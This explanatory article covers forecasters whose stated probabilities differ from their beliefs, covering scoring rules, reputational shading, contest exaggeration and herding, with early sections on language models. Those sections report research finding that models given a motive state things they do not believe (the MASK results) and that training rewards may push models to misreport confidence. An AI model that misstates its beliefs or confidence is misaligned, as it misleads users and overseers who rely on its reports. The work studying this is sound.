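# When stated probabilities differ from beliefs, in human forecasters and language models

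## What does it mean for a stated probability to depart from a belief?

A probability forecast gives the chance that a claim will turn out to be true, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a bank fails within the year. Weather services, economists and intelligence analysts issue such forecasts, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots, when a user asks how sure they are. Readers usually take the number as a report of what the forecaster believes, and often it is. But a forecaster who gains from looking well informed or winning a contest may do better by giving a different number, and the same may be true of a language model whose training rewards some answers over others.

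Two forecasters, Ines and Paul, each give a 90% probability to every event in a long series, and 70% of the events happen. Ines believes the probability is 90%, while Paul believes it is 70% but says 90% because his clients like a confident adviser. Their records are identical, and both look overconfident. But they would act differently if someone privately offered them a ticket that costs 80 cents and pays a dollar if the next event happens. Ines would buy it because she thinks it is worth 90 cents, and Paul would decline because he thinks it is worth 70.

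Three quantities describe the case. Let *p* be the probability that the available evidence supports, *q* the probability the forecaster believes, and *r* the probability the forecaster states. The belief error is *q − p*, the reporting gap is *r − q*, and together they make up the whole error in the stated number:

r − p = (r − q) + (q − p)

We can use outcomes to estimate only the left-hand side, and only as an average. The example assumes that the evidence supports 70% for every event, but a real record mixes easy and hard cases. We can't tell from a good record, any more than from a bad one, whether a forecaster states what she believes. Suppose a third forecaster, Clara, believes 50% on the same evidence but states 70% to please the same sort of client. Her record will be good even though she misstates her belief.

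| | Evidence supports | Believes | States | Belief error | Reporting gap | Error visible in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 70% | 90% | 90% | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Paul | 70% | 70% | 90% | 0 | +20 | +20 |
| Clara | 70% | 50% | 70% | −20 | +20 | 0 |

The distinction matters even to a reader who only wants a usable number. Subtracting 20 points from both Ines's and Paul's forecasts works if the habit is stable, but Paul's 20 points depend on his clients. His number will move if what he gains by sounding sure changes, while Ines will keep saying 90% until something changes her mind. Ines therefore needs better evidence or more practice, and Paul needs a different reward.

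In meteorology, *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a forecast's "consistency", its match with the forecaster's own judgment, from its "quality", its match with the weather that followed. By these definitions, Ines and Paul have equal quality, but only Ines is consistent. Meteorologists call a reporting gap "hedging" (Jolliffe, 2008, *The impenetrable hedge*). A forecaster hedges whenever their forecast differs from their judgment. In ordinary speech hedging means softening a claim, but Paul hedges in the meteorologists' sense by sounding surer than he is.

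In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test whether language models' statements match their beliefs, using true-or-false claims instead of probabilities. They ask a model about a fact in neutral terms, take its consistent answer as its belief, and then ask again in a setting that gives it a motive to say something false. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing the statement with the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60).

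A yes-or-no question would not reveal Paul's distortion, however, because it appears only when he has to give a number. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the value that the speaker considers most probable, so an honest answer can be wrong. When asked only whether the event will happen, Paul says yes, which is honest by that definition.

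*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to the numerical case. It trains a language model to search the news and forecast events, and it divides the model's shortfall into two gaps. The "information gap" is the difference between the best forecast that all the published news would support and the best forecast that the articles the model found would support. The "reporting gap" is the difference between the best forecast on those articles and the number the model gives. These gaps only partly match the terms above, because neither is defined in terms of belief. By the paper's definition, Ines and Paul both have a reporting gap of 20 points. The training improved both the search and the reporting, but a smaller reporting gap could come from sounder beliefs, franker reports or both.

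### Scoring a forecaster from outside

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines it as the condition that a fraction *p* of the predictions made with confidence *p* are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the fraction that came true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts. If a forecaster states 90% for half of the events and 70% of those happen, and states 60% for the other half and 60% of those happen, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. Ines and Paul each have an ECE of 0.20, and Clara has an ECE of zero.

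ECE has a well-known flaw, which is that it doesn't measure whether a forecaster can tell one case from another. Someone who knows only that 70% of such events happen can say 70% every time and get an ECE of zero. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) also criticizes ECE for lumping calibrated but uninformative forecasts together with forecasts that distinguish between cases. The choice of bins also affects the ECE.

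The Brier score partly removes the incentive to state a probability that differs from one's belief. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that weather forecasters were "playing the system" by working out which forecast would score well instead of what the weather would be. He proposed scoring each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of these scores, and lower is better.

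Brier's own example has ten forecasts of rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19. Saying 30% every time, which is perfectly calibrated, would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2. Most work on yes-or-no questions counts only one of them, which halves the figures. Ye and colleagues, whose questions can have many possible outcomes, sum over all of them, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.)

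What makes the score useful here is that it removes the motive for a reporting gap. Suppose a forecaster believes *q*, states *r*, and receives as reward the negative of the squared error. By the forecaster's own lights the event happens with probability *q*, for a reward of −(1 − r)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − *q*, for a reward of −r². The expected reward is

−q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r² = −r² + 2qr − q = −(r − q)² − q(1 − q)

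The term q(1 − q) does not contain *r*, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The term −(r − q)² is zero when *r* equals *q* and negative otherwise. The best report is therefore the belief itself, whatever that belief is. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule, an idea that Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) trace back at least to Winkler and Murphy's work in 1968.

Under many natural-looking scoring rules, forecasters don't get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference, rather than the squared difference, between the reported probability *r* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the event is 70% likely then expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − *r*) + 0.3*r*, or 0.7 − 0.4*r*. This is lowest at *r* = 1, so the forecaster does best by reporting 100%. The scoring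 rule produces a 30-point gap between belief and report even when no clients or prizes are involved.

The proof has two limits. First, properness concerns the forecaster's belief, which may be poor. Ines expects an average penalty of 0.09 per forecast if she says 90%, and more if she says anything else. Her actual average is 0.25, which she can learn only from her record. Second, a small departure from belief adds very little to the expected penalty. When Paul says 90% but believes 70%, he adds 0.2² = 0.04 per forecast, and a five-point departure would add 0.0025. A modest outside reward for sounding sure is enough to outweigh that.

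Discrimination is a separate property, which describes how well a confidence signal ranks true cases above false ones, whatever its scale. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect ranking. If three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.5, the correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

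AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all five of those above leaves it at 0.83 but changes the calibration. A forecaster who inflates every number by a consistent rule, so that 60% becomes 80% and 70% becomes 90%, therefore gets the same AUROC as before. The person who says 70% every time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. When researchers compare what a model states with what they read from its internals, the result often depends on which of these measures they use.

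### The same terms for a language model

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. For example, an answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of about 0.65. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call this the only confidence signal that exists by construction, but it isn't necessarily the model's belief.

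A token probability concerns what text comes next, so if a model could phrase an answer in four ways, the answer's probability may be spread over all four. When asked how sure it is, the model might write "90%", but those characters are also tokens with their own probabilities, and the number need not match the probability the model gave its answer. It isn't settled which of the two is the better guide. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier studies reached opposite conclusions, and that which signal looks better can depend on the method of measurement, even for the same answers.

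With a language model, unlike a human forecaster, researchers can also look for a belief in the hidden activations, the lists of numbers the model computes, layer by layer, between reading the text and choosing a token. These activations may contain information that never reaches the text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate a quantity from them, such as the chance that the answer is correct, without changing the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) illustrates why probes are useful. In it, a model states a confidence of 90 for a wrong answer, while a probe on the same kind of model is well calibrated across four sets of factual questions. The method requires access to the model's internals, which services that return only text do not provide.

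That looks like Paul's case, but it might be something else. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, stated confidence depends both on whether the model internally registers its uncertainty and on whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. A model can fail at the second even when it has nothing to gain from misstating its uncertainty.

Whether a model has something to gain depends on its training. A model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing, and at that stage it continues text more than it answers questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives one such model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. After post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's answers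 with examples and rewards, a model gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

Post-training usually begins by training the model to imitate examples of good answers. Rewards come in two main forms. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. With automatically checked answers, a program determines the reward by testing the result, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or running a piece of code. The grader is the person, reward model or automatic check that assigns the reward. It ordinarily has access to the text but not the activations. Friedl and colleagues conclude that developers cannot simply reward a model for reporting its belief, because the belief may be hidden from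 them as well. Paul's clients cannot simply reward him for reporting his belief either, for the same reason.

"Belief" is a working term here. For Paul, it means roughly the probability his private bets would reveal. For a model, it means a degree of confidence that we attribute to it independently of any single report, based on its activations or on many responses taken together. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer one hidden number from a model's answers to some questions and test whether it predicts the answers to others. Tests described later address whether a quantity found in either way should count as a belief, and a model could fail them. It would then still have a stated probability and a calibration record, but there would be no reporting gap, because there would be no belief to compare with the stated probability.

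## Why do reputation and prizes lead forecasters to misreport?

Paul overstated his confidence because his clients liked a confident adviser. Clients who only want to know which adviser has the best information can also give an adviser a reason to misreport, and so can a contest with a prize for the most accurate forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyzed both situations with one model in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. They found that a forecaster who wants a reputation for good information can gain by shading, or moving her report toward what her audience already expects. In a contest, she gains by exaggerating, or moving her report away from what they expect.

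The forecasters in this model predict a quantity, such as next year's economic growth, instead of the probability of an event, so a forecaster's belief is their expected value for that quantity.

### The honest forecast

Call next year's growth *x*. Before doing any private research, everyone agrees that *x* has a normal distribution with mean μ and precision ν. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high ν means that people are already fairly sure.) Each forecaster then gets a private signal *s*, perhaps from her own model of the economy. The signal equals *x* plus normal noise with precision τ. An honest forecaster combines the signal with the shared expectation by Bayes' rule and reports the result:

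E(x|s) = (τs + νμ) / (τ + ν)

Suppose everyone expects growth of 2% and a forecaster called Nora gets a signal of 4%. If the signal and the shared expectation are equally precise (τ = ν = 1), she weights them equally and expects 3%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

Honest forecasts can look timid because they stay close to what everyone already expected. Suppose everyone expected growth of 2%, and each forecaster averages that figure with her own noisy signal. If growth is really 4%, honest forecasters will say 3% on average. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that this pattern follows from sensible use of noisy information, although journalists often take it as evidence of herding. A better sign of honesty is that the forecast is uncorrelated with its own error. Someone who hears a forecaster say 3%, and knows that everyone expected 2%, still can't guess whether 3% will prove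 too high or too low.

### Trying to look well informed

Nora's clients want to know how precise her signals are, because a forecaster with precise signals will be worth hiring again. In the basic model, neither she nor her clients know yet how precise they are. The clients can't see her signal, but they can work it out from her forecast. When the growth figures come out, they can check how close the signal was, and the closer it was, the more talented they think she is.

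If the clients assume that Nora is honest, they undo her averaging. A forecast *m* then implies a signal of

ŝ = [(τ + ν)m − νμ] / τ

which is 2*m* − 2 in the example, so they read a forecast of 3% as a signal of 4%. But Nora doesn't want them to think she saw 4%. She knows that a signal so far above the shared expectation probably contains some upward noise, and she expects growth of 3%. The signal most likely to look good later is therefore 3%, her own expected value. To make her clients infer that signal, she solves 2*m* − 2 = 3 and reports 2.5%.

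In general, Nora reports what an honest forecaster would report after seeing the signal E(x|s). She has averaged with the shared expectation twice, which squares the weight on her real signal:

m = (τ/(τ + ν))² s + [1 − (τ/(τ + ν))²] μ

With equal precisions this is a quarter of 4% plus three quarters of 2%, or 2.5%.

Suppose growth turns out to be 3%. If Nora had forecast 3%, she would have been exactly right, but her clients would have concluded that her signal was a full point off. Forecasting 2.5% instead makes her miss by half a point but leads them to conclude that her signal was exactly right. Across all the outcomes she considers possible, shading her forecast this way cuts the expected squared distance between growth and her apparent signal from 1.5 to 0.5, while raising the expected squared error of her forecast from 0.5 to 0.75.

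Nora has a motive to shade her forecast only because she has both public and private information. If there were no shared expectation, or if her signal contained no noise, her expected value would equal her signal and she would gain nothing by shading.

### When clients see through the shading

Clients who understand Nora's motive will correct for the shading and infer from her report of 2.5% that her signal was 4%, not 3%. Nora then has a reason to report 2.25%, which is what they would now expect from someone with a signal of 3%. If they correct for that too, she moves to 2.125%, and so on toward 2%.

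The process never settles on a rule that lets clients recover the signal, because under any such rule, a forecaster with signal *s* would rather send the report that the rule assigns to the signal E(x|s). Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that the game has no fully revealing equilibrium. In an equilibrium, forecasters can't gain by reporting differently, and clients can't gain by interpreting the reports differently.

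Some information can still get through. In one equilibrium, Nora reveals only whether her signal was above or below 2%. With a signal above 2% she expects growth above 2%, so she also expects to look better for having said "above", and she has no reason to lie. If she puts her answer as a growth figure, she gives the growth that one would expect from knowing the direction alone:

μ ± √(2τ / (πν(ν + τ)))

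In the example, these figures are 1.44% and 2.56%. Nora says 2.56%, and so does a colleague whose signal is 2.1% and who believes 2.05%. Nora's reporting gap is −0.44 points and her colleague's is +0.51. The gaps average to zero across everyone who says 2.56%, so clients who treat that number as the forecaster's belief make no systematic mistake, but they can't tell Nora from her colleague. In another equilibrium, forecasters say the same thing whatever they know, and clients ignore them.

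Economists call this kind of communication "cheap talk" because a report affects the speaker only through what listeners conclude from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, showed that the failure of honesty doesn't depend on normal distributions. When signals vary continuously and carry information about the expert's talent, full honesty is impossible for almost any combination of prior beliefs and preferences. One exception is an expert whose signal is either exactly right or pure noise. She can't gain by reporting a different value, because no other value has a real chance of being exactly right.

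Ottaviani and Sørensen give two reasons why the 2.5% forecast matters even if shading defeats itself. Actual clients may not be fully rational, in which case shading works on them, and a forecaster who cares about accuracy as well as reputation may shade even in equilibrium.

### Why a fixed rule restores honesty

The clients could get an honest forecast by promising in advance to judge Nora only by |*m* − *x*|, the distance between her forecast and actual growth. She would then want the forecast itself to be as close as possible, so she would report 3%.

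A penalty equal to the absolute difference does no harm here, even though it led someone who believed 70% to report 100% in the earlier example. The penalty rewards a forecaster for reporting the median of her belief, which for a normal distribution is the same as the mean. For a yes-or-no event, the median is zero or one unless the two outcomes are equally likely.

The promise is hard to keep because, once the growth figures are out, clients can learn more about Nora's talent by working out her signal than by looking at her forecast error. Anyone deciding whether to hire her next year will want to use that information, and if she foresees this, she will shade her forecast again. A rule such as the Brier score therefore protects honesty only if the score is what the forecaster cares about.

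### Forecasters who know their own talent

A forecaster who knows how precise her signals are has a different problem, because she also wants her clients to know how precise they are. Given the same 4% signal, a forecaster whose signals have a precision of 3 believes 3.5%, while one whose signals have a precision of 1/3 believes only 2.5%. Talented forecasters' beliefs differ more from the shared expectation, so clients may take a forecast far from that expectation as a sign of talent.

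In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a forecaster who knows something about her own ability can gain by exaggerating instead of moving toward the shared expectation. This happens if clients expect her to report her expected value honestly. If they expect her to report her raw signal, she still moves toward the shared expectation, though in one of the paper's examples a more able forecaster has a weaker incentive to do so. The direction of the distortion thus depends on what the forecaster knows about herself and on what her audience thinks the number means. A fully rational audience would correct for any general tilt, so the gaps between reports and beliefs can't all go in one direction.

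### Competing for a prize

Reputation is a loose sort of reward. A contest has fixed rules, like the *Wall Street Journal*'s twice-yearly forecasting survey, which typically gives the most accurate economist a write-up. Ottaviani and Sørensen model a contest with a very large number of entrants, in which the closest forecast wins and those who tie share the prize. With so many entrants, Nora wins only if she is exactly right, and then she shares with everyone else who was exactly right. Her expected winnings are proportional to

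(her probability density for x = m) / (the density of rivals who report m when x = m)

Suppose that all Nora's rivals are honest. The numerator, her chance of being right, is highest at 3%, which is what she believes. The denominator, the number of people she would share the prize with if she were right, is highest at 2%. This is because each rival averages their own signal with 2%, so few of them will have said 5% even if growth is 5%. If Nora moves from 3% to 3.2%, her chance of being right falls by about 4%, but the number of people she would share with falls by about 20%, so she does better by moving.

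To find out how far, suppose that each rival puts weight *A* on her own signal and the rest on μ. The logarithm of the ratio is then, apart from a constant,

−(τ + ν)(m − E(x|s))²/2 + τ((1 − A)/A)²(m − μ)²/2

At the best report the slope of this expression is zero:

(τ + ν)(m − E(x|s)) = τ((1 − A)/A)²(m − μ)

Honest rivals have *A* = 1/2 in the example, which gives 2(*m* − 3) = *m* − 2, so Nora should report 4%, her raw signal. But if her rivals all reason this way and report their raw signals, then *A* = 1 and the right-hand side vanishes. Her best reply is then an honest 3%. In equilibrium the forecasters use a weight *C* between these extremes, which is the best reply to rivals who also use *C*. Substituting *A* = *C* and *m* = *Cs* + (1 − *C*)μ reduces the condition to ν*C*² = τ(1 − *C*), and the positive solution is

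C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / (2ν)

When τ = ν = 1, the weight is about 0.618, and Nora reports about 3.24%. The weight is always higher than the honest weight but below one.

Contestants have a stronger incentive to move away from the shared expectation when public information is good. If that expectation is at least about 1.6 times as precise as the private signals, a contestant facing honest rivals has no best forecast, because a more extreme one always does at least as well. An equilibrium still exists, because rivals who exaggerate leave less competition near the shared expectation. Contestants with no private information also spread out, and when there are very many of them, their forecasts reproduce the prior distribution of growth. Wide disagreement among contestants is therefore poor evidence that any of them has private information.

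A contest forecast is biased, given the forecaster's signal, but a reader who knows the rule can correct it. The reader can recover Nora's 4% signal and her 3% belief from her 3.24% forecast. Nora doesn't mind, because the prize depends on the number she published, not on what anyone infers from it. When her reputation is at stake, she has to prevent that inference. The table shows the resulting accuracy when τ = ν = 1, averaged over all the signals a forecaster might get.

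| Way of reporting | Weight on signal | Forecast after a 4% signal | Mean squared error | Error after a reader corrects for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 3% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Shaded, to clients who expect honesty | 0.25 | 2.5% | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| Above or below only, to clients who understand the motive | (two values) | 2.56% | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| Contest equilibrium | 0.62 | 3.24% | 0.528 | 0.500 |

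The above-or-below report is the least accurate of the four and the only one from which a reader can't recover the forecaster's belief.

Competition alone doesn't make forecasters exaggerate. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen consider experts who care how their reputation compares with their rivals'. If the errors in their signals are independent and each expert maximizes an expected payoff that depends on everyone's talent, they report as they would if each cared only about her own reputation. Only a reward for rank, such as a prize for coming first, changes their reports.

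### Reputation and prizes together

Most professional forecasters care about both. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine the two motives by raising the reputational payoff to the power δ, raising the contest payoff to the power 1 − δ, and multiplying them. The ratio θ = δ/(1 − δ) measures how much reputation matters relative to the contest. In equilibrium, forecasters put this weight on their signals:

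α(θ) = [√(τ² + 4ντ − 8θν²/(τ + ν)) − τ] / (2ν)

When θ is zero, this is the contest weight *C*. As θ rises, the weight falls, and it equals the honest weight τ/(τ + ν) only when

θ = τν / (2(τ + ν))

With τ = ν = 1, Nora reports honestly only if θ = 1/4. She then reports 3%, although neither of her two motives is a motive for honesty. If θ is 1/2, she reports about 2.73%. She shades her report this way even though her clients can work out her signal, because moving further toward 2% would now hurt her in the contest. As θ approaches 1, the weight she gives her signal falls to zero. Above 1, clients can no longer recover the signal, and reports become coarse, as they do when only reputation matters.

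The balance also depends on how good the forecasters' information is. If θ is still 1/4 and every forecaster's signal has a precision of 3, the honest weight is 0.75 and forecasters use 0.764, a slight exaggeration. If the precision is 1/3 instead, the limit beyond which reports become coarse, τ(τ + ν)/(2ν), falls to about 0.22, which is below θ, so the same incentives no longer support any rule of this kind. A reward that makes one group of forecasters honest can therefore fail with a group that is better or worse informed.

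Marinovic and colleagues conclude that judging forecasters only by relative performance may yield more informative forecasts. Forecasters would exaggerate, but their reports would still contain their information.

### Probabilities of yes-or-no events

Similar incentives apply when the forecast is a probability. In an example from *Reputational cheap talk*, an expert receives a signal that an event will or won't happen, and the signal is right 75% of the time. Clients can't observe the signal, so they judge her by whether her statement proves right. If everyone initially thinks the event is 70% likely and she receives a "no" signal, she lowers her estimate to 44% and says no. If everyone initially thinks it is 80% likely, the same signal lowers her estimate only to 57%. She is then more likely to be right if she says yes, so she has a reason to hide her signal. She can be honest only if the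 shared probability is between 25% and 75%. Outside that range, she can't credibly convey any information.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, let the strength of the signal vary as well. In one case, the shared probability is 50% and the expert, who is of middling expected ability, might believe anything from 25% to 75% after seeing her signal. In the most informative equilibrium, she says only "more likely" or "less likely", which listeners can translate as 62.5% or 37.5%, so they learn the direction of her evidence but not its strength. She can't convey even the direction if the shared probability is more than about 0.7 percentage points away from 50%. No expert, however good her reputation, can convey anything when the shared probability is below a third or above two thirds.

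These figures are not estimates for real experts. The limit of two messages depends on the kind of signal assumed, and the paper includes an example with a different kind of signal in which three messages are possible. In the growth model, which uses normal distributions, an expert can always reveal at least whether her signal was high or low.

Prizes also distort reported probabilities, even when the organizer uses a proper scoring rule. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modeled forecasters who care about both their score and beating another forecaster. They found that such a forecaster should typically report a probability closer to zero or one than she believes. Suppose that she and an honest rival both believe 70%. She can report 70% and tie, or report 71% and beat him if the event happens, which she considers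 70% likely. Reporting 71% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001. Pennock, Krause and colleagues (2023) make the same point about competitions for a single prize, and they propose rules meant to reward the most accurate forecaster without distorting the reports.

A forecaster can state a probability more extreme than her belief without exaggerating in the sense used here. If she believes 70%, her audience expects 90%, and she says 80%, she has shaded her forecast toward the audience's expectation. Telling exaggeration from shading therefore requires knowing what the audience expected, which a record of stated probabilities and outcomes doesn't include.

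### Herding in sequence

The forecasters discussed so far report at the same time. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modeled managers who decide one after another, and found that they may copy earlier decisions and ignore their own information to protect their reputations. Good managers in the model tend to receive similar signals, while bad managers receive unrelated noise, so a manager who contradicts a predecessor raises the suspicion that one or both of them are bad.

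Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding doesn't require this similarity. Suppose everyone thinks an investment has a 60% chance of success, and each manager's signal is independently right 70% of the time. Anna gets a good signal, which raises her estimate to 78%, and she invests. Everyone can infer her signal from her choice, so the shared estimate also rises to 78%. Ben then gets a bad signal, which cancels Anna's good one and leaves him at 60%. Success is still more likely than failure, and his reputation depends on being right, so he invests as well. He would have done the same after a good signal, so others can't infer his signal from his choice.

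Ben's choice could also lose his employer money. If the investment gains $1 million when it succeeds and loses $2 million when it fails, he expects it to lose $200,000. Scharfstein and Stein's result that copying requires similarity between good managers' signals came from a special case, which in this example would be a starting estimate of exactly 50%. Ben would then be undecided, and the similarity would tip him toward copying.

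People who invest their own money can herd even if they don't care about reputation. When many others have already bought, their choices may be stronger evidence than an investor's own private signal, and copying them is then sensible. Such an investor acts on his beliefs, while Ben makes an investment he would refuse if the money were his. An outsider who sees only the decisions can't tell the two kinds of herd apart.

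In *Professional advice*, the same thing happens when experts speak in turn. If the first says "more likely", the shared probability rises from 50% to 62.5%. That is too far from 50% for the second expert to be credible, so she repeats the first expert's message whatever her own signal was. Everyone after her does the same, so a hundred agreeing experts may supply no more information than the first.

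### Lopsided penalties and partisan advice

Some forecasters face a larger penalty for missing in one direction than in the other. Ottaviani and Sørensen, citing earlier work by Granger and Zellner, note that such a forecaster generally shouldn't report her expected value. Suppose Nora's penalty per point is three times as large when her forecast is too high as when it is too low. Her best report is then about 2.52%, the figure she thinks growth has a 25% chance of falling below.

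Her report of 2.52% is almost the number she would give if she were shading for her reputation. After a low signal, though, the two motives would move her report in opposite directions. If the signal is 0%, Nora believes 1%. Shading would raise her report to 1.5%, toward the shared expectation of 2%, but the lopsided penalty would lower it to about 0.52%. We can't tell from one forecast which motive is at work, but we might be able to from a series of forecasts on both sides of the shared expectation. Reporting 2.52% needn't mislead anyone if Nora's client loses more from overestimating growth and has asked for a cautious figure.

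Partisan advisers care about what their listeners do. Crawford and Sobel modeled this case in 1982, and much of the later work on cheap talk builds on their model. Suppose a broker wants her client to buy somewhat more stock than is good for him. If he believed whatever estimate she gave, she would overstate it. He knows this and discounts what she says, so she would overstate it further, and he can trust only rough statements, such as that the stock looks good or bad. Nora doesn't care what her clients do with her forecast, so her reports become coarse for a different reason. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen stress that Crawford and Sobel assume a conflict of interest from the start, whereas in their own model the conflict arises from how clients judge talent.

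Partisanship also affects the average forecast. Reputation and prizes make Nora's forecasts too high in some years and too low in others, depending on her signal, and these errors cancel over many years. When Marinovic and colleagues extend their mixed model to forecasters whose audience rewards optimism, the forecasts are too high on average.

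## Do human forecasters shade their reports in practice?

The models predict what Nora will report given what she believes. Economists testing them on real forecasters can see the published forecasts and the figures that came out later, but not anyone's private signals or beliefs. They therefore usually use the orthogonality test, which relies on the fact that an honest forecast is uncorrelated with its own error.

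A forecast's error is the forecast minus the outcome, and its deviation is the forecast minus the consensus, the average of the forecasts already published. If Nora exaggerates, her forecasts tend to be too high when they are above the consensus and too low when they are below it, so her errors and deviations are positively correlated. If she shades her forecasts toward the consensus, they stop short of where her evidence points, and the correlation is negative.

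Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, put this in a formula. Let *h* be the weight on a forecaster's private signal that would make her forecasts most accurate, and *k* the weight she uses. Then

expected error = (1 − h/k) × deviation

The slope, 1 − *h*/*k*, is zero for an honest forecaster with sound beliefs, positive if she gives her signal too much weight and negative if she gives it too little. It measures how far the forecast is from what the evidence supports, so it can't separate a reporting gap from a belief error. Suppose Vera's signals are as good as Nora's, but she thinks they are about 1.6 times as precise as they are. After a 4% signal, she believes growth will be 3.24% and reports that. In a contest, Nora also reports 3.24% after a 4% signal, although she believes growth will be 3%.

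| | Believes | Forecasts | Deviation from a 2% consensus | Expected error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, honest | 3% | 3% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nora, shading for her reputation | 3% | 2.5% | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Nora, in a contest | 3% | 3.24% | +1.24 | +0.24 | 0.19 |
| Vera, honest but overconfident | 3.24% | 3.24% | +1.24 | +0.24 | 0.19 |

Much of the dispute about human forecasters is over whether they are more like Vera or more like Nora in a contest.

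Some studies use a simpler measure, the distance between a forecast and the consensus, and treat forecasters who stay close as herding, the usual word in this literature for shading toward other forecasters. Chen and Jiang show that this can mislead, because distance depends on how good a forecaster's signals are as well as on how much weight she gives them. Suppose an able analyst should give her signals a weight of 0.8 but uses 0.7, while a weak one should use 0.3 but uses 0.4. The able analyst is herding and the weak one is exaggerating, yet the able analyst's forecasts will typically lie about 7% farther from the consensus.

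### Stock analysts

Brokerages employ analysts to publish forecasts of companies' earnings. Chen and Jiang applied the test to 1.37 million of these forecasts, made by 5,306 analysts between 1985 and 2001. They found a slope of 0.19, which means that the analysts gave their private information about 23% more weight than they should have. Chen and Jiang cite similar evidence from Zitzewitz.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, reached the same conclusion with a test designed to be robust to problems such as correlated errors. Analysts share information, and an unexpected shock to an industry pushes all their errors in the same direction, so a hundred forecasts may amount to little more than one independent observation. The test showed that analysts' forecasts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information, rather than herding towards it.

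Chen and Jiang's analysts leaned toward whichever information was more favorable to the company, so exaggeration is a poor description of what they did. When they were above the consensus, the slope was 0.75, so each extra cent above it went with 0.75 cents of extra error. When they were below it, the slope was −0.14, which means they hadn't gone low enough. Only 50.6% of all forecasts overshot, but the share was 67% for favorable forecasts and 41% for unfavorable ones.

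That looks more like partisan advice than a wish to stand out, and analysts have reasons to give such advice. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, the optimistic ones were more likely to make a good career move, such as joining a more prestigious brokerage. When an analyst's own employer had underwritten the company's shares (sold them to investors on the company's behalf), career moves depended more on optimism and less on accuracy.

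Career concerns can also push analysts toward the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts and, at a given level of accuracy, after bold ones. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. Chen and Jiang's objection applies to this last finding, because inexperienced analysts with weaker signals would stay closer even if they reported honestly. The dismissals are harder to explain this way, but they show only that inexperienced analysts have a reason to shade their forecasts.

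Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, studied two decades of year-end forecasts in *Business Week* and found that economists' forecasts became more radical and less accurate as the economists grew older and more established. If the older economists had made more radical forecasts because they knew more, they should also have been more accurate. Their loss of accuracy therefore suggests exaggeration, though overconfidence could also explain it. Lamont, who once worked for a forecasting firm, told The University of Chicago Magazine that forecasters are paid for their reputation and for bringing in clients. Stark, in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the analysis in 1997 with a different survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. Stark attributed the conflicting results to a difference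 in method between the two surveys.

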